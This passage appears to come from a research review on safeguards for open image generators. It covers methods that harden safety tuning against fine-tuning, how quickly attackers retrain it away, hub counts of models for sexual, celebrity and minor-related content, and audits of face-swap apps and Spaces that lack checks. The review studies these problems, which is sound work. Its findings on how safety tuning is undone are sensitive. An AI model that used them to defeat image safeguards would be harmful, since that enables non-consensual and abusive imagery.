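Keeping track of every simulated training step would take too much memory. ResAlign instead approximates θ* as the weights w that minimise

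F(w) + ½‖w − θ‖²

where F is the error on the user's pictures. The second term keeps w close to the starting point, since most people fine-tune only briefly.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has a single weight and is safe when that weight is below 0.5. Ordinary safety tuning sets the weight to 0. Fine-tuning on a user's pictures then moves it towards 3, with F(w) = ¼(w − 3)². The formula gives θ* = (θ + 1.5)/1.5, so the weight ends up at 1 and the model is unsafe. ResAlign would allow for this by setting the starting weight lower. From −0.9, the same fine-tuning takes the weight only to 0.4, which is still safe.

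The example also shows that the approach protects less the harder somebody trains, because the starting point matters less. If the pull is four times as strong, θ* = (θ + 6)/3, and a model that starts at −0.9 ends up at 1.7. Li and colleagues simulate many kinds of fine-tuning to cover more cases, though no developer can simulate everything a determined person might try. They report that ResAlign keeps models safer than earlier methods do, even when the training data contains some harmful pictures.

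*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) presents a method for hardening a model that has already been through safety tuning. The method identifies the directions in which training on harmless concepts tends to move the weights, then restricts the safety changes to directions at right angles to these. If a user later trains the model on pictures that resemble those concepts, the safety changes should mostly remain intact. There is less reason to expect protection when the new pictures are unlike any of those concepts, or when someone wants to reverse the safety changes.

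*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop people from deliberately reversing a model's safety tuning. It alternates between training that preserves the model's performance on harmless pictures and training that makes it worse at an unwanted concept. The model's inner layers may still carry information about the concept even when the final picture is spoiled, so GIFT also pushes their signals towards random noise.

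Art styles provide a harmless test. A model from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style learned it again within 100 training steps. With GIFT, the style did not return until about step 600. After that, the model began to produce near-copies of the training pictures, but still couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. IMMA, an older defence, was stronger against retraining, and retrained models produced only noise. But it badly damaged harmless pictures and made the model harder to customise for legitimate purposes. Abdalla and colleagues ran their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much smaller model than those in the FLUX family.

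### The unmeasured cost of removal

Someone who deliberately retrains a tuned model on harmful pictures can quickly restore its abilities, and Li and colleagues cite research in which 20 training steps were largely enough. The academic evidence therefore gives little support to Black Forest Labs' expectation that tuning will raise the expertise, data and computing that an attacker needs. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that an attacker could fine-tune a model erased with ESD essentially as easily as the ordinary one. In the substitution argument, c, the effort that tuning adds for a determined misuser, would then be close to zero.

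None of these studies tested Black Forest Labs' own tuning. The revised version of SPQR includes a FLUX model with safety tuning that the researchers added, and its robustness scores were close to those on Stable Diffusion. If the data filter for FLUX.2 kept a concept out, an attacker has to teach it to the model instead of reviving it, which probably takes more pictures and more computing. The largest FLUX.2 model also takes more computing to train than a 2022 model, but that would be true without any safety tuning.

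Cinder's attacks compared checkpoints from before and after tuning, and Black Forest Labs could use the same checkpoints to measure the cost of removal. Outside teams would try to make each one reach the same success rate and picture quality on a chosen concept. The cost that tuning adds is

c = C_after − C_before

where C_after is what a team spends on the tuned checkpoint and C_before is what it spends on the earlier one. The teams should record the number of pictures, GPU-hours and hours of work separately, because the company predicts an increase in all three. A safeguard that doubles the GPU-hours but needs no extra skill would mostly inconvenience people without much money.

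To measure the expertise needed, the company would need teams ranging from hobbyists who have made a few LoRAs to professional engineers. It should also report the shortest time as well as the average. If nine teams take 50 hours each and one takes two (invented figures), the average is about 45 hours, but the fastest team could share its model with everyone after two hours.

This can be tested without anyone making abusive pictures. The company could use the same tuning to suppress some harmless concepts, ask the teams to restore them, and publish how much effort that took but not the methods. The choice of concepts would affect the result, because a rare object may be easy to suppress thoroughly, whereas nudity overlaps with much that the model still has to draw. The test should therefore include concepts with a similar overlap, such as one breed of dog in a model that must still draw all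 the others.

A second, cheaper experiment would test fine-tuning by people with no bad intentions. The company could fine-tune FLUX.2 on the kinds of pictures its customers use, with LoRAs of several ranks and captions in several languages, and then repeat Cinder's prompts. If the success rate of attacks stayed low, deployers could customise the model without much worry. If it rose, they would know to test each new checkpoint before releasing it to users.

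## Counts of community checkpoints and LoRAs

Model hubs show what people upload and how often others download it. Researchers have used these records to study which base models people alter, for what purposes, and what happened after a developer filtered a model or a hub tightened its rules.

### Models advertised for restricted purposes

The broadest count, by Wang and colleagues, covers eight hubs up to the end of May 2026. They treated a purpose as harmful if at least one of the seven hubs that publish rules prohibits or restricts it. They searched the hubs for 99 keywords based on those rules, such as "nudify" and "weapon", then used GPT-5 to pick out models whose descriptions openly advertise a harmful purpose. This left 22,806 LoRAs and 1,141 checkpoints, or 23,947 models in total.

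| Advertised purpose | Models | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles and props | 17,499 | 73% |
| Explicit anatomy and fetishes | 9,623 | 40% |
| Characters and brands that belong to someone else | 9,065 | 38% |
| Realistic sexual content | 5,934 | 25% |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 4.6% |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 | 4.0% |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 | 3.9% |
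| Violence, gore and horror | about 940 | 3.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most of the models advertise several purposes.

Much of this material is lawful pornography of imaginary adults, or fan art that may infringe copyright but doesn't harm anyone the way NCII does. Only three of the seven hubs restrict the largest category, sexualised poses, and Civitai, which hosts the most of these models, isn't one of them. Real people and minors, the categories closest to NCII and AI CSAM, each make up less than 5% of the total.

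The counts for the small categories are also the least certain. GPT-5's classifications matched those of human reviewers 90% of the time, which is good enough for a category of 17,499 models. But if GPT-5 wrongly put a hypothetical 1% of the other models into the category for real people, 230 of the 935 models in that category would be errors. GPT-5 also missed some real people whose names the uploaders had disguised.

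The researchers searched for words like "NSFW" (not safe for work) and found 28,948 text-to-image models, 83% of which advertised a restricted purpose. Because these search terms favor such models, the 83% is not an estimate of the share of harmful models on these hubs.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a better estimate for Civitai. Its counts imply that about a third of the models built on Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL carry the site's NSFW label. Even this estimate depends on honest labelling, and *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that hubs rely heavily on uploaders' tags and do little to verify them.

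### How people fine-tune in practice

The laboratory tests of benign fine-tuning used clean sets of harmless pictures and a few standard settings. Records from the hubs suggest that ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards more than most of those tests did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 63,288 LoRAs on one large platform. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as background to a method for identifying a LoRA's subject without running it. Of the LoRAs with a readable rank, 47% had rank 16 and about 22% had rank 32 or higher. Alam and colleagues found that a rank-16 LoRA weakened a UCE safety edit considerably more than a rank-4 one, so the typical LoRA is at the more damaging end of the range they tested.

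About a fifth of the surveyed LoRAs came with detailed training records, all from the same training program. In half of these, the text encoder had also been retrained. He et al. found that LoRA training of only the text encoder undid much of a UCE edit.

The training pictures are often not harmless either. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and add-ons on Civitai, some of which still contained the captions from their training pictures. About half of those with readable captions had at least one sexual tag, and 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Most creators had used automatic captioning tools, usually ones whose vocabulary comes from an anime image board and includes many explicit terms, so some of the tags may be wrong. A single tag also doesn't make a whole training set pornographic.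 But in the tests by Kim and colleagues, drawings on the border between safe and unsafe did the most damage to safety tuning, and these training sets probably contain many such drawings.

### Copies, downloads and bans

Wang and colleagues counted every version and every copy of a model separately. The hubs label 9,760 of the 23,947 models (40.76%) as copies. One archive, which indexes models from other hubs and has no published content rules, accounts for 8,318 of these. If every copy had an original elsewhere in the sample, there would be about 14,200 separate models. The true number is hard to determine because some originals no longer exist and some uploaders post the same model on several hubs without saying so.

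Downloads are even more concentrated. The archive's models have 23,023 recorded downloads each on average, compared with 1,549 on Civitai and 699 on Hugging Face. Multiplying each hub's average by its number of models gives

23,023 × 8,318 ≈ 191.5 million downloads for the archive

and about 208.9 million for all eight hubs together. The archive's share is therefore just under 92%.

Much of the archive consists of links to files on other sites, so its figures may include downloads from those sites and don't show that nine out of ten people get these models from the archive. The averages are a poor guide to a typical model because the most popular one has 19 million downloads, about 9% of the total, and 11 others have more than a million each. Download counts also exclude people who use the models through a website. Two companies that run image generators for other people's apps offer 3,930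 of the models, and their customers never need to download a file.

The archive keeps models available after a hub has banned them. Of its 8,318 entries, 997 (11.99%) were for models that Civitai had removed. Those 997 are about 4% of the whole sample. Neither percentage is the survival rate of banned models. To calculate that, researchers would also need to count the banned models that have disappeared, which no longer show up in any search.

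The proportion is much higher among models shared for making sexual images. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected links from a 4chan board where users request and trade such images, mostly of real people. Nearly all the sexual models were shared through links to one archive, and 63.0% of the models shared there had disappeared from their original hub at least once. People have most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone, which probably explains much of the gap between 12% and 63%. Determined misusers can therefore often still get a banned model from another source.

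It takes relatively few people to keep the files available. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to 942 Hugging Face repositories owned by 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories had missing or empty descriptions, which makes them harder for moderators to notice.

### What the altered models add

Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the community models and 18 of the base models behind them. They gave each model 34 harmful prompts and had a vision model rate the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. On these prompts, the base models averaged 3.07 and the community models 3.12. The community models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose, and 3.49 when those prompts included the words that activate a LoRA.

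The difference is smaller than one might expect from models built for restricted purposes. Part of it may come from the prompts, since the 3.42 covers only each model's own subject while the base models' average covers all subjects. Most of the base models chosen for this work evidently produce harmful pictures already, and the LoRA mainly adds a particular pose, character or person. A score from 1 to 5 can't capture how much that addition matters, because a nude of an imaginary woman and a nude of the user's neighbour might both score 4.

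Community checkpoints can also be worse for people who don't want harmful images. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints on Civitai two one-word prompts, "woman" and "man", with identical settings. Most of the women were nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. The bias was weaker in the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. One picture per prompt is too few to measure the bias, but the test shows how easily an illustrator who picks a popular checkpoint for its looks can lose the original models' safer defaults. Software safeguards are usually missing too, at least from models with a restricted purpose. Of the 1,141 checkpoints in the eight-hub sample, 45 came with a safety checker, and eight of those included instructions for switching it off.

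### Which base models people choose

If safety tuning deterred the people who build harmful models, they would tend to avoid tuned base models. The two largest surveys seem to give opposite impressions of whether they do.

| Base model | Models advertised for restricted purposes, eight hubs | All surveyed LoRAs, one platform |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL and its descendants | 64.4% | 18.5% |
| Other Stable Diffusion versions | 21.8% | 6.0% |
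| FLUX | 8.9% | 68.7% |
| Z-Image | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Others | 0.6% | 3.8% |

The first column uses counts from Wang and colleagues and leaves out the 8% of models with no stated base. The second column comes from Africa and colleagues. In the eight-hub sample, more than half of the models with a known base are based on two descendants of SDXL.

The SDXL family's share of the restricted models is 3.5 times its share of the surveyed LoRAs, while FLUX's is 0.13 times. If the columns could be combined, an SDXL LoRA would be 27 times as likely as a FLUX LoRA to have a restricted purpose.

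That calculation works only if both columns describe the same hubs. Suppose 10% of LoRAs for every base model have a restricted purpose, but one hub hosts only SDXL LoRAs and another hosts only FLUX LoRAs. Counting restricted LoRAs on the first hub and all LoRAs on the second would put the restricted share of FLUX LoRAs at 0% instead of 10%.

The real samples come from hubs with different communities. Many of the models in the eight-hub sample are for anime and cartoon art, which the SDXL descendants are known for. The Institute surveyed a single platform, where one training program had produced 45% of the LoRAs. If that program's users mostly work with FLUX, they could account for much of FLUX's lead. The eight-hub sample also goes back to October 2022, almost two years before the first FLUX model came out.

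A third sample falls between the two. Of the 4,216 models that Cui and colleagues collected from links on 4chan in early 2026, 35.9% used SDXL and 29.5% used FLUX. People interested in sexual images of real people evidently do not generally avoid FLUX.

These figures mostly concern FLUX.1, whereas the strongest evidence of safety tuning is for FLUX.2. The eight-hub sample includes 1,844 models for FLUX.1 and only 116 for FLUX.2. It also includes 830 for Z-Image, which made explicit pictures more readily than FLUX.2 [klein] in most of *InGuard*'s tests. We would expect this difference if tuning discouraged people from building harmful models, but Qwen-Image, which also did worse than FLUX.2 [klein] in most of those tests, has only 148. Qwen-Image is much larger than Z-Image, so people may prefer a model that fits on a home computer. FLUX.2 has also had much less time than FLUX.1 to accumulate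 add-ons. A fair test would compare the share of all new add-ons that are restricted for each model, on the same hub and at the same time after release.

### Models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models of real people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Wagner and Cetinic instead used the site's own flag for real people and found 33,804 add-ons, about 15% of all those on Civitai. The close agreement suggests that the total is about right for models that uploaders or the site had labelled.

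Some of the subjects were not famous. One had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, and some uploaders needed only about 20 photographs of a person. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the models and "nsfw" on only 46 models, but uploaders had a reason to be discreet because Civitai at the time banned sexual images of real people from its site while allowing models that could be used to make them elsewhere. In a detailed sample of more than 2,000 models of real people, 96% depicted women.

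The 34,439 models came from only 2,804 uploaders and averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Half of the uploaders had shared just one model, but one had shared 975. Some people also make models to order. Wang and colleagues found a group of 668 linked models whose makers advertised 914 completed commissions, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes paid requests on Civitai. Most users of these models therefore never have to train one or undo any safety tuning themselves.

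Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out. To see whether FLUX.1 was responsible, Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled LoRAs that had "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in their names and at least 250 downloads.

| LoRAs on Civitai | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| Depict a real person | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
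| Have a sexual purpose in the name | 233 (3.3%) | 164 (5.3%) |
| Downloads of those depicting a real person | 759,049 | 721,705 |

On the same hub, FLUX LoRAs were about three times as likely as Stable Diffusion ones to depict a real person. In about five months, they attracted nearly as many downloads as the Stable Diffusion ones had in two years. The share of FLUX LoRAs depicting real people was 44.3% in December 2024 and was still growing when the study ended.

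FLUX.1 drew more convincing people than earlier open models, and LoRAs made it easy to customise, so its release plausibly caused the jump. But old LoRAs don't work with a new base model, so some of the new uploads must have been replacements for existing ones of the same celebrities. The study ended too early to show whether the proportion would have fallen once people had rebuilt their collections.

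The August jump fits the view that a better base model increases misuse. It can't show how much safety tuning would have reduced that misuse, because both families in the comparison came before FLUX.2. Repeating the count for FLUX.2 would be less informative than it sounds, because Civitai no longer allows models of real people and users of an editing model don't have to train a LoRA of the person. LoRA counts will miss more of the misuse as editing models spread.

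### How users responded to Stable Diffusion 2.0

The release of the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 was a natural experiment. The previous version was still available, and Stability AI released the next one, SDXL, within a year. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai built on each generation. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures.

| Base model | NSFW models | NSFW models for each other model | All models (approximate) | NSFW share |
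|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 113,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 1,100 | 17% |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 47,000 | 41% |

Kamachee and colleagues call this a "notable empirical success story of data filtering", while acknowledging that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed. The number of NSFW models is certainly striking. It was about 200 times lower for the filtered generation than for the one before. But that number is the product of two others:

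NSFW models = all models × NSFW share

The NSFW share only halved, from 33% to 17%, while the total fell by a factor of about 100. Most of the difference therefore comes from people building very little of any kind on Stable Diffusion 2.

The filter was only one reason they stayed away. One Reddit user wrote that people had "abandoned" the model "because it can not generate any NSFW content". Others complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. The complaint about NSFW content was exaggerated. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced about half as many pictures with nudity as its predecessor.

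People who wanted sexual images could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to Wagner and Cetinic, the share of images on Civitai with an NSFW rating rose from 41% in January 2023, two months after the filtered model came out, to 80% in December 2024. The rating seems to cover everything above the site's all-ages level, so many of these images were probably mild. These figures provide no evidence that the filter reduced the total number of sexual images.

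Stable Diffusion 2.0 had little or no advantage over the older model for this purpose (n − u in the substitution argument was close to zero or even negative), so hardly anyone had a reason to retrain it. The filter also seems to have driven away many of Stability AI's ordinary users. Kamachee and colleagues believe that the company went back to training on NSFW images for SDXL, though SDXL's technical report doesn't cover this.

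A filtered model can still attract many NSFW versions if it has a large lead over its competitors. Alibaba reported filtering all the training data for its open video generator, Wan 2.1, by NSFW score. Kamachee and colleagues found that the Wan 2 family accounted for 62% of the NSFW video models in their searches of Civitai and an archive, and 41% of the other video models. Alibaba gave few details, so its filter may have been weak. But people are also more willing to do the extra training a filtered model needs when that model is much better than the alternatives.

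### After Civitai changed its rules

Many of Civitai's models appeared on the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. Wang and colleagues report that the archive hosted 62% of the restricted models in their sample with a creation date in that month, and that 79% of those had arrived on 24 April. Together with the figures for Civitai, these percentages imply that the archive gained at least 570 restricted models that day.

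The researchers describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of platform. A few archivists copying models in bulk before Civitai could delete them would explain the speed at least as well. A migration would mean that Civitai had disrupted a community by driving away thousands of individual uploaders, whereas bulk copying would have left the uploaders where they were.

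Restricted models seem to have kept arriving on Civitai at nearly the same rate, with 451 new ones in April and 446 in May, a fall of about 1%. This is weak evidence that the rules failed. The sample counts a model as restricted if any of seven hubs restricts it, and Civitai still allowed much of that material. A sharp fall in the newly banned kinds could be hard to detect among hundreds of uploads that the change didn't affect. The researchers also collected their data about a year later, so the 451 leaves out any April uploads that Civitai had deleted by then. If the new rules led to many deletions, the original April figure was higher and the real fall was larger.

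A second change, in May 2025, was easier to interpret because it banned a whole category. Under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai stopped hosting models of real people. Users organised to preserve them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, which prohibits sexual content without consent. According to 404 Media, a news site whose reporting Kamachee and colleagues summarise, some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

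The 5,000 rescued add-ons would be about 15% of the 33,804 add-ons of real people that Wagner and Cetinic had counted on Civitai that January. Other archives may hold more, and anyone who had already downloaded a file could keep it. But casual visitors, who could once find a celebrity's LoRA with a single search on a well-known site, now had to know where else to look.

The eight-hub sample includes only 935 models of real people a year later, but comparing this total with the earlier one doesn't show whether the ban worked, because the two studies searched differently. Wang and colleagues searched for words such as "nudify", so they would have missed a LoRA that carries only an actress's name. Hawkins and colleagues had found such LoRAs by using the "Celebrity" tag.

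*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a stronger design to study finished images. It examined three forums around the time that Congress passed a law against deepfake pornography and a leading deepfake site shut down. It compared each forum's deepfake sections with its sections for other pornography, which should have followed similar trends without these events. People shared and requested more deepfakes on all three forums, and some forums also gained new contributors. Users of the closed site apparently moved to others. The study can't show whether total activity rose or fell, because it doesn't count what the closed site would have hosted.

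Researchers could study Civitai's rules in the same way. They would take records from before the deletions, compare uploads of the newly banned kinds with adult uploads that the site still allowed, and follow both groups across the other hubs.

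## What users request and which safeguards deployers keep

Counts of community models leave out everyone who never downloads one. People who use an image generator through a web page or phone app depend on the deployer's safeguards as well as the developer's.

### Missing checks on Hugging Face Spaces

In *Unmoderated by Design*, the research group AI Forensics studied both deployers and users on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The researchers began with the code of popular Spaces. On 25 June they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to search the code of those that produce images or video for any step that checks users' inputs or the generated outputs.

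Only 3% of the Spaces checked outputs, and none checked inputs. Those that checked outputs mostly used the safety checker made for Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and add with a few lines of code. Safety checkers were about as rare among the community checkpoints in the eight-hub survey.

The audit could have missed some safeguards, because a Space's code wouldn't show safety tuning in the model's weights or filtering by a company's server that handles the Space's requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't report how many Spaces GLM-5.2 processed or its error rate. But even if it missed two-thirds of the checks, only 9% of the Spaces would have had one.

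### Face-swap apps

Many Spaces are free demonstrations whose makers may never have thought about misuse. Phone apps must pass a store's review, so one might expect their companies to take more care. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested apps that put the face from one photograph onto the body in another. They found 420 apps by searching Apple's and Google's stores for "face swap", and 155 worked and let users supply both photographs.

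On each app, the researchers tried to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body. They used four pairs of AI-generated pictures, showing a light-skinned man and woman and a dark-skinned man and woman.

| Result | iPhone apps | Android apps | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made all four nude pictures | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Blocked some of them | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

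None of the apps advertised this use. An app's popularity, store description and terms of service did not predict whether it had a working filter. A third of the unsafe apps (36 of 109) had terms that banned explicit content. Some displayed a warning but still made the picture.

Some filters also protected certain people less than others. Eight of the 16 partly safe apps failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. The most popular app in the study, with more than 100 million Android installations, failed only on the dark-skinned man.

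Google requires apps that generate content with AI to block sexual and other restricted material, while Apple has no such specific rule. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the gap between the two stores. However, the stores could also attract different developers, and most of the Android apps failed despite the rule.

Safety tuning would do little to fix these apps. The user supplies the nude picture, so the model only has to move a face, which even a model that had never learned to draw a nude could do. The app has to check the pictures instead. Most developers are well placed to do this because their apps process the pictures on a server. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discuss face data, 81 work this way.

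### A week of logged requests

To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face and logged what visitors submitted. The Spaces never generated anything and showed every visitor a generic error message. They did not advertise sexual content, and a notice told visitors not to submit personal information or material they had no rights to.

In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. To limit their own exposure, they sorted the requests with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that accepts text and images, and checked a subset by hand. The numbers below are calculated from the percentages in their report.

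| Kind of request | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 789 | 73% |
| Sexual, seeking to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 655 | 61% |
| Sexual, targeting a minor | 53 | 4.9% |
| Not sexual | 292 | 27% |

The second row accounts for 83% of the sexual requests, and 95% of the people in those pictures were women. The third row accounts for 6.7%. Most of the non-sexual requests were everyday jobs, such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph.

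Recognisable people, such as celebrities, accounted for only 3.6% of the requests. By contrast, Cui and colleagues found 864 sexual LoRAs shared on 4chan that each depict a specific person, and 98.6% of them depict female celebrities. A LoRA takes work to train and reaches a larger audience if its subject is famous, whereas people can edit a neighbour's photograph without training one.

The 61% may include requests from visitors who weren't trying to make NCII, since some may have uploaded pictures of themselves, a consenting partner or a woman who doesn't exist. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the people were real. If, for illustration, a third of the pictures showed imaginary people, requests to undress or sexualise a real person would make up about 40% of the total.

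The number of requests targeting minors is even less certain. Gemma had to estimate age from a picture or a few words, and even people often disagree about whether someone in an AI-generated image is a child. The report gives no error rate. If Gemma wrongly flagged 2% of the other 736 sexual requests, about 15 of the 53 flagged requests would be mistakes. It may also have missed some. Even so, at least a few visitors in a single week were almost certainly trying to make AI CSAM on an ordinary-looking public web page.

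### Is 73% a lower bound?

Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73% a lower bound on the share of sexual content that such Spaces process, because nothing about their own Spaces invited it. This makes sense for Spaces that advertise themselves as nudifiers, which surely attract a higher share, but the true figure for ordinary editing Spaces could easily be lower.

One reason is the kind of person who tries an unknown Space. Anyone who wants a background removed can use many well-known apps. People whose requests those apps have refused have more reason to look further, so they may be over-represented in the log. If so, the log is also a sign that some people switch tools after a refusal.

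The error message may have inflated the figure too. Some visitors probably reworded their request and tried again. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that identified a user, so one person making three attempts looks the same as three people making one each. Removing duplicates takes out only repeats that match. If visitors with sexual requests each sent k times as many different requests as other visitors, their share of all visitors was

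0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27k)

Sexual requests made up 73% of the total. If the visitors who sent them each made three times as many requests as other visitors (k = 3), they were 47% of all visitors. The other visitors may well give up sooner, since people who only want a background removed can easily do it elsewhere. But if those other visitors each sent twice as many requests as the visitors with sexual requests (k = 0.5), the visitors with sexual requests were 84% of all visitors.

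Removing duplicates may have distorted the mix of requests. Many people type the same two or three words to get a background removed, while the sexual requests printed in the report are mostly longer and more individual. If the researchers matched duplicates by text alone, fifty people asking for the same simple edit would count as one request. The report doesn't explain how they matched duplicates.

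The figure could also be too low because the notice about rights put some people off, or because Gemma missed euphemisms, especially across 33 languages.

The log is too limited to estimate precisely how common sexual requests are, but no plausible correction would make them rare. Even with k = 10, they came from 21% of visitors. The log is much weaker evidence about open-weight models in general, because it doesn't include people who run a model at home.

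### What tuning could do about plain requests

In the requests printed in the report, visitors bluntly described what they wanted to see. They didn't disguise their wording, install anything or look for an altered model. They behaved like opportunistic misusers, the group for whom tuned defaults could matter most. When a Space has no checks in its code, the only safeguard left is whatever the developer built into the model.

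That safeguard was missing or too weak in most of the leading editing models. Bouchaud and Semenzin identified nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a single, plainly worded request to undress them. Seven complied. One request per model is too few to estimate a success rate, but the results show that a beginner could have done the same. The other two models may have had effective safety tuning or may just have been bad at this edit.

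Tuning one more of these models would help only a little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose nine Spaces run the nine models, each model always gives the same result, and a visitor tries Spaces in random order but gives up after two failures. The chance that the visitor leaves with nothing is

(f/9) × (f − 1)/8

where f is the number of models that fail to produce the picture.

| Models that fail | Chance that the visitor gives up with nothing |
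|---|---|
| 2 (as in the test) | 3% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 7 | 58% |
| 9 | 100% |

Tuning only a few models protects few people, because users can open another Space with one click. Each additional tuned model helps more than the last. A single developer's tuning could block nearly all plain requests to its own model and still prevent very few pictures, while the same tuning in most of the popular models would stop many casual visitors. Someone willing to try all nine models would get the picture unless every model failed to produce it.

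Real visitors don't pick Spaces at random, and they don't all give up after two attempts. Hugging Face, which hosts many Spaces, might be able to measure how often visitors switch by counting how many people who visit a Space that blocks nude pictures open another editing Space within the hour. It could publish only the totals. The count would miss people who leave the site.

A hub can also look for Spaces that are able to make NCII. The project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype, announced in August, that does this by testing Spaces automatically.

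### How young people find the tools

Surveys can reach people who never appear in a Space's log, but their estimates of the share of teenagers who make such images range from 2% to 55%.

| Survey | Respondents in the US | What they had made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | Deepfake nudes of someone else | 2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 people aged 13–17 | Any AI-generated nudes or sexual content | 8% |
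| Steel | 557 people aged 13–17 | A nude of themselves, made with a nudification tool | 55% |

Different questions explain part of the gap. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) asked only about images of other people. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) also counted fictional characters. Among those who had made such content or knew someone who had, 51% said that it showed fictional people, and 63% that it showed themselves or people they knew. (They could choose several answers.)

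The 55% comes from Steel (2026), *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, and it is hard to believe. Steel used a commercial panel that rewards its members for taking part. Of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form and the questions, 967 agreed, so the families who took part may differ considerably from the rest. Of the 936 young people who started the survey, 264 gave an age outside the range, although the panel had selected them as teenagers. This suggests that many respondents were careless or weren't the people the panel had selected. Answers also didn't differ significantly between those who filled in the survey alone and those with a parent in the room, which is odd for a question about sexualized images.

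Thorn's survey took place only about three months before Steel's, so a sudden change in behaviour is unlikely to explain the difference between their results. Thorn's 2% is probably too low, since people are reluctant to admit to abuse, but it comes closest to measuring non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

Thorn also asked the 24 people who had made deepfake nudes how they found the tool. Of these, 71% found it through social media, 53% through search engines and 25% through a direct link someone sent them. With so few people, the social media figure could easily be anything from about 50% to 85%. Other evidence also suggests that these tools are easy to find. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes specialised communities where people trade models, but people can find an app without knowing about them. An audit cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that obvious search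 terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to a nudify app within the first 20 results.

These young people often gave impulsive motives. One wanted revenge on bullies, another had accepted a dare, and a third was curious. Some named dedicated AI apps and others general photo editors. People like this might well stop if the first app refused, but search results like these make a second app easy to find. The surveys don't show which models the apps ran on, so we can't tell from them how many of these images better tuning of open models would have prevented.

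The Common Sense Media survey also provides rare data on accidental exposure outside the laboratory. Of the 466 teenagers who had come across AI-generated sexual content by accident, 15% (about 70 people, or 5% of everyone surveyed) had seen some while using an AI app for something else, such as editing a photo or talking to a chatbot. Some of them may have seen an advertisement or another user's picture, so the figure may overstate how many asked for something innocent and got a nude. Far more (58%) had come across such content in social media feeds, where a safer generator protects them only if the people posting the images use it.

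### Paying someone else to make a LoRA

Civitai users who can't find the right model can post a "bounty", a paid request that other users compete to fulfil. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 2,984 (62%) were for a LoRA and 1,475 (30%) were for finished images.

About 48% of the requests were NSFW, and the share rose over time, passing half in September 2024. A request counted as NSFW if its text asked for such content or if any of its example pictures was rated R or higher, which covers partial nudity and graphic violence as well as pornography. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged sexual content in only 23% of the requests that had pictures.

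Much of the rest was harmless. The largest other category was fictional characters, with 30% of all requests. A fan of an obscure cartoon may need a LoRA because the base model was trained on too few pictures of its main character, a gap unrelated to safeguards.

Real people were the subject of 323 requests, of which 289 were for women and 24 were NSFW. The low NSFW count is only partly reassuring, because a LoRA trained on clothed photographs can later be combined with a sexual one. Civitai was supposed to show a notice on requests for real people that only work-safe pictures were allowed, but the notice was missing from 10 of the 24 NSFW requests. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but some were still posted after that.

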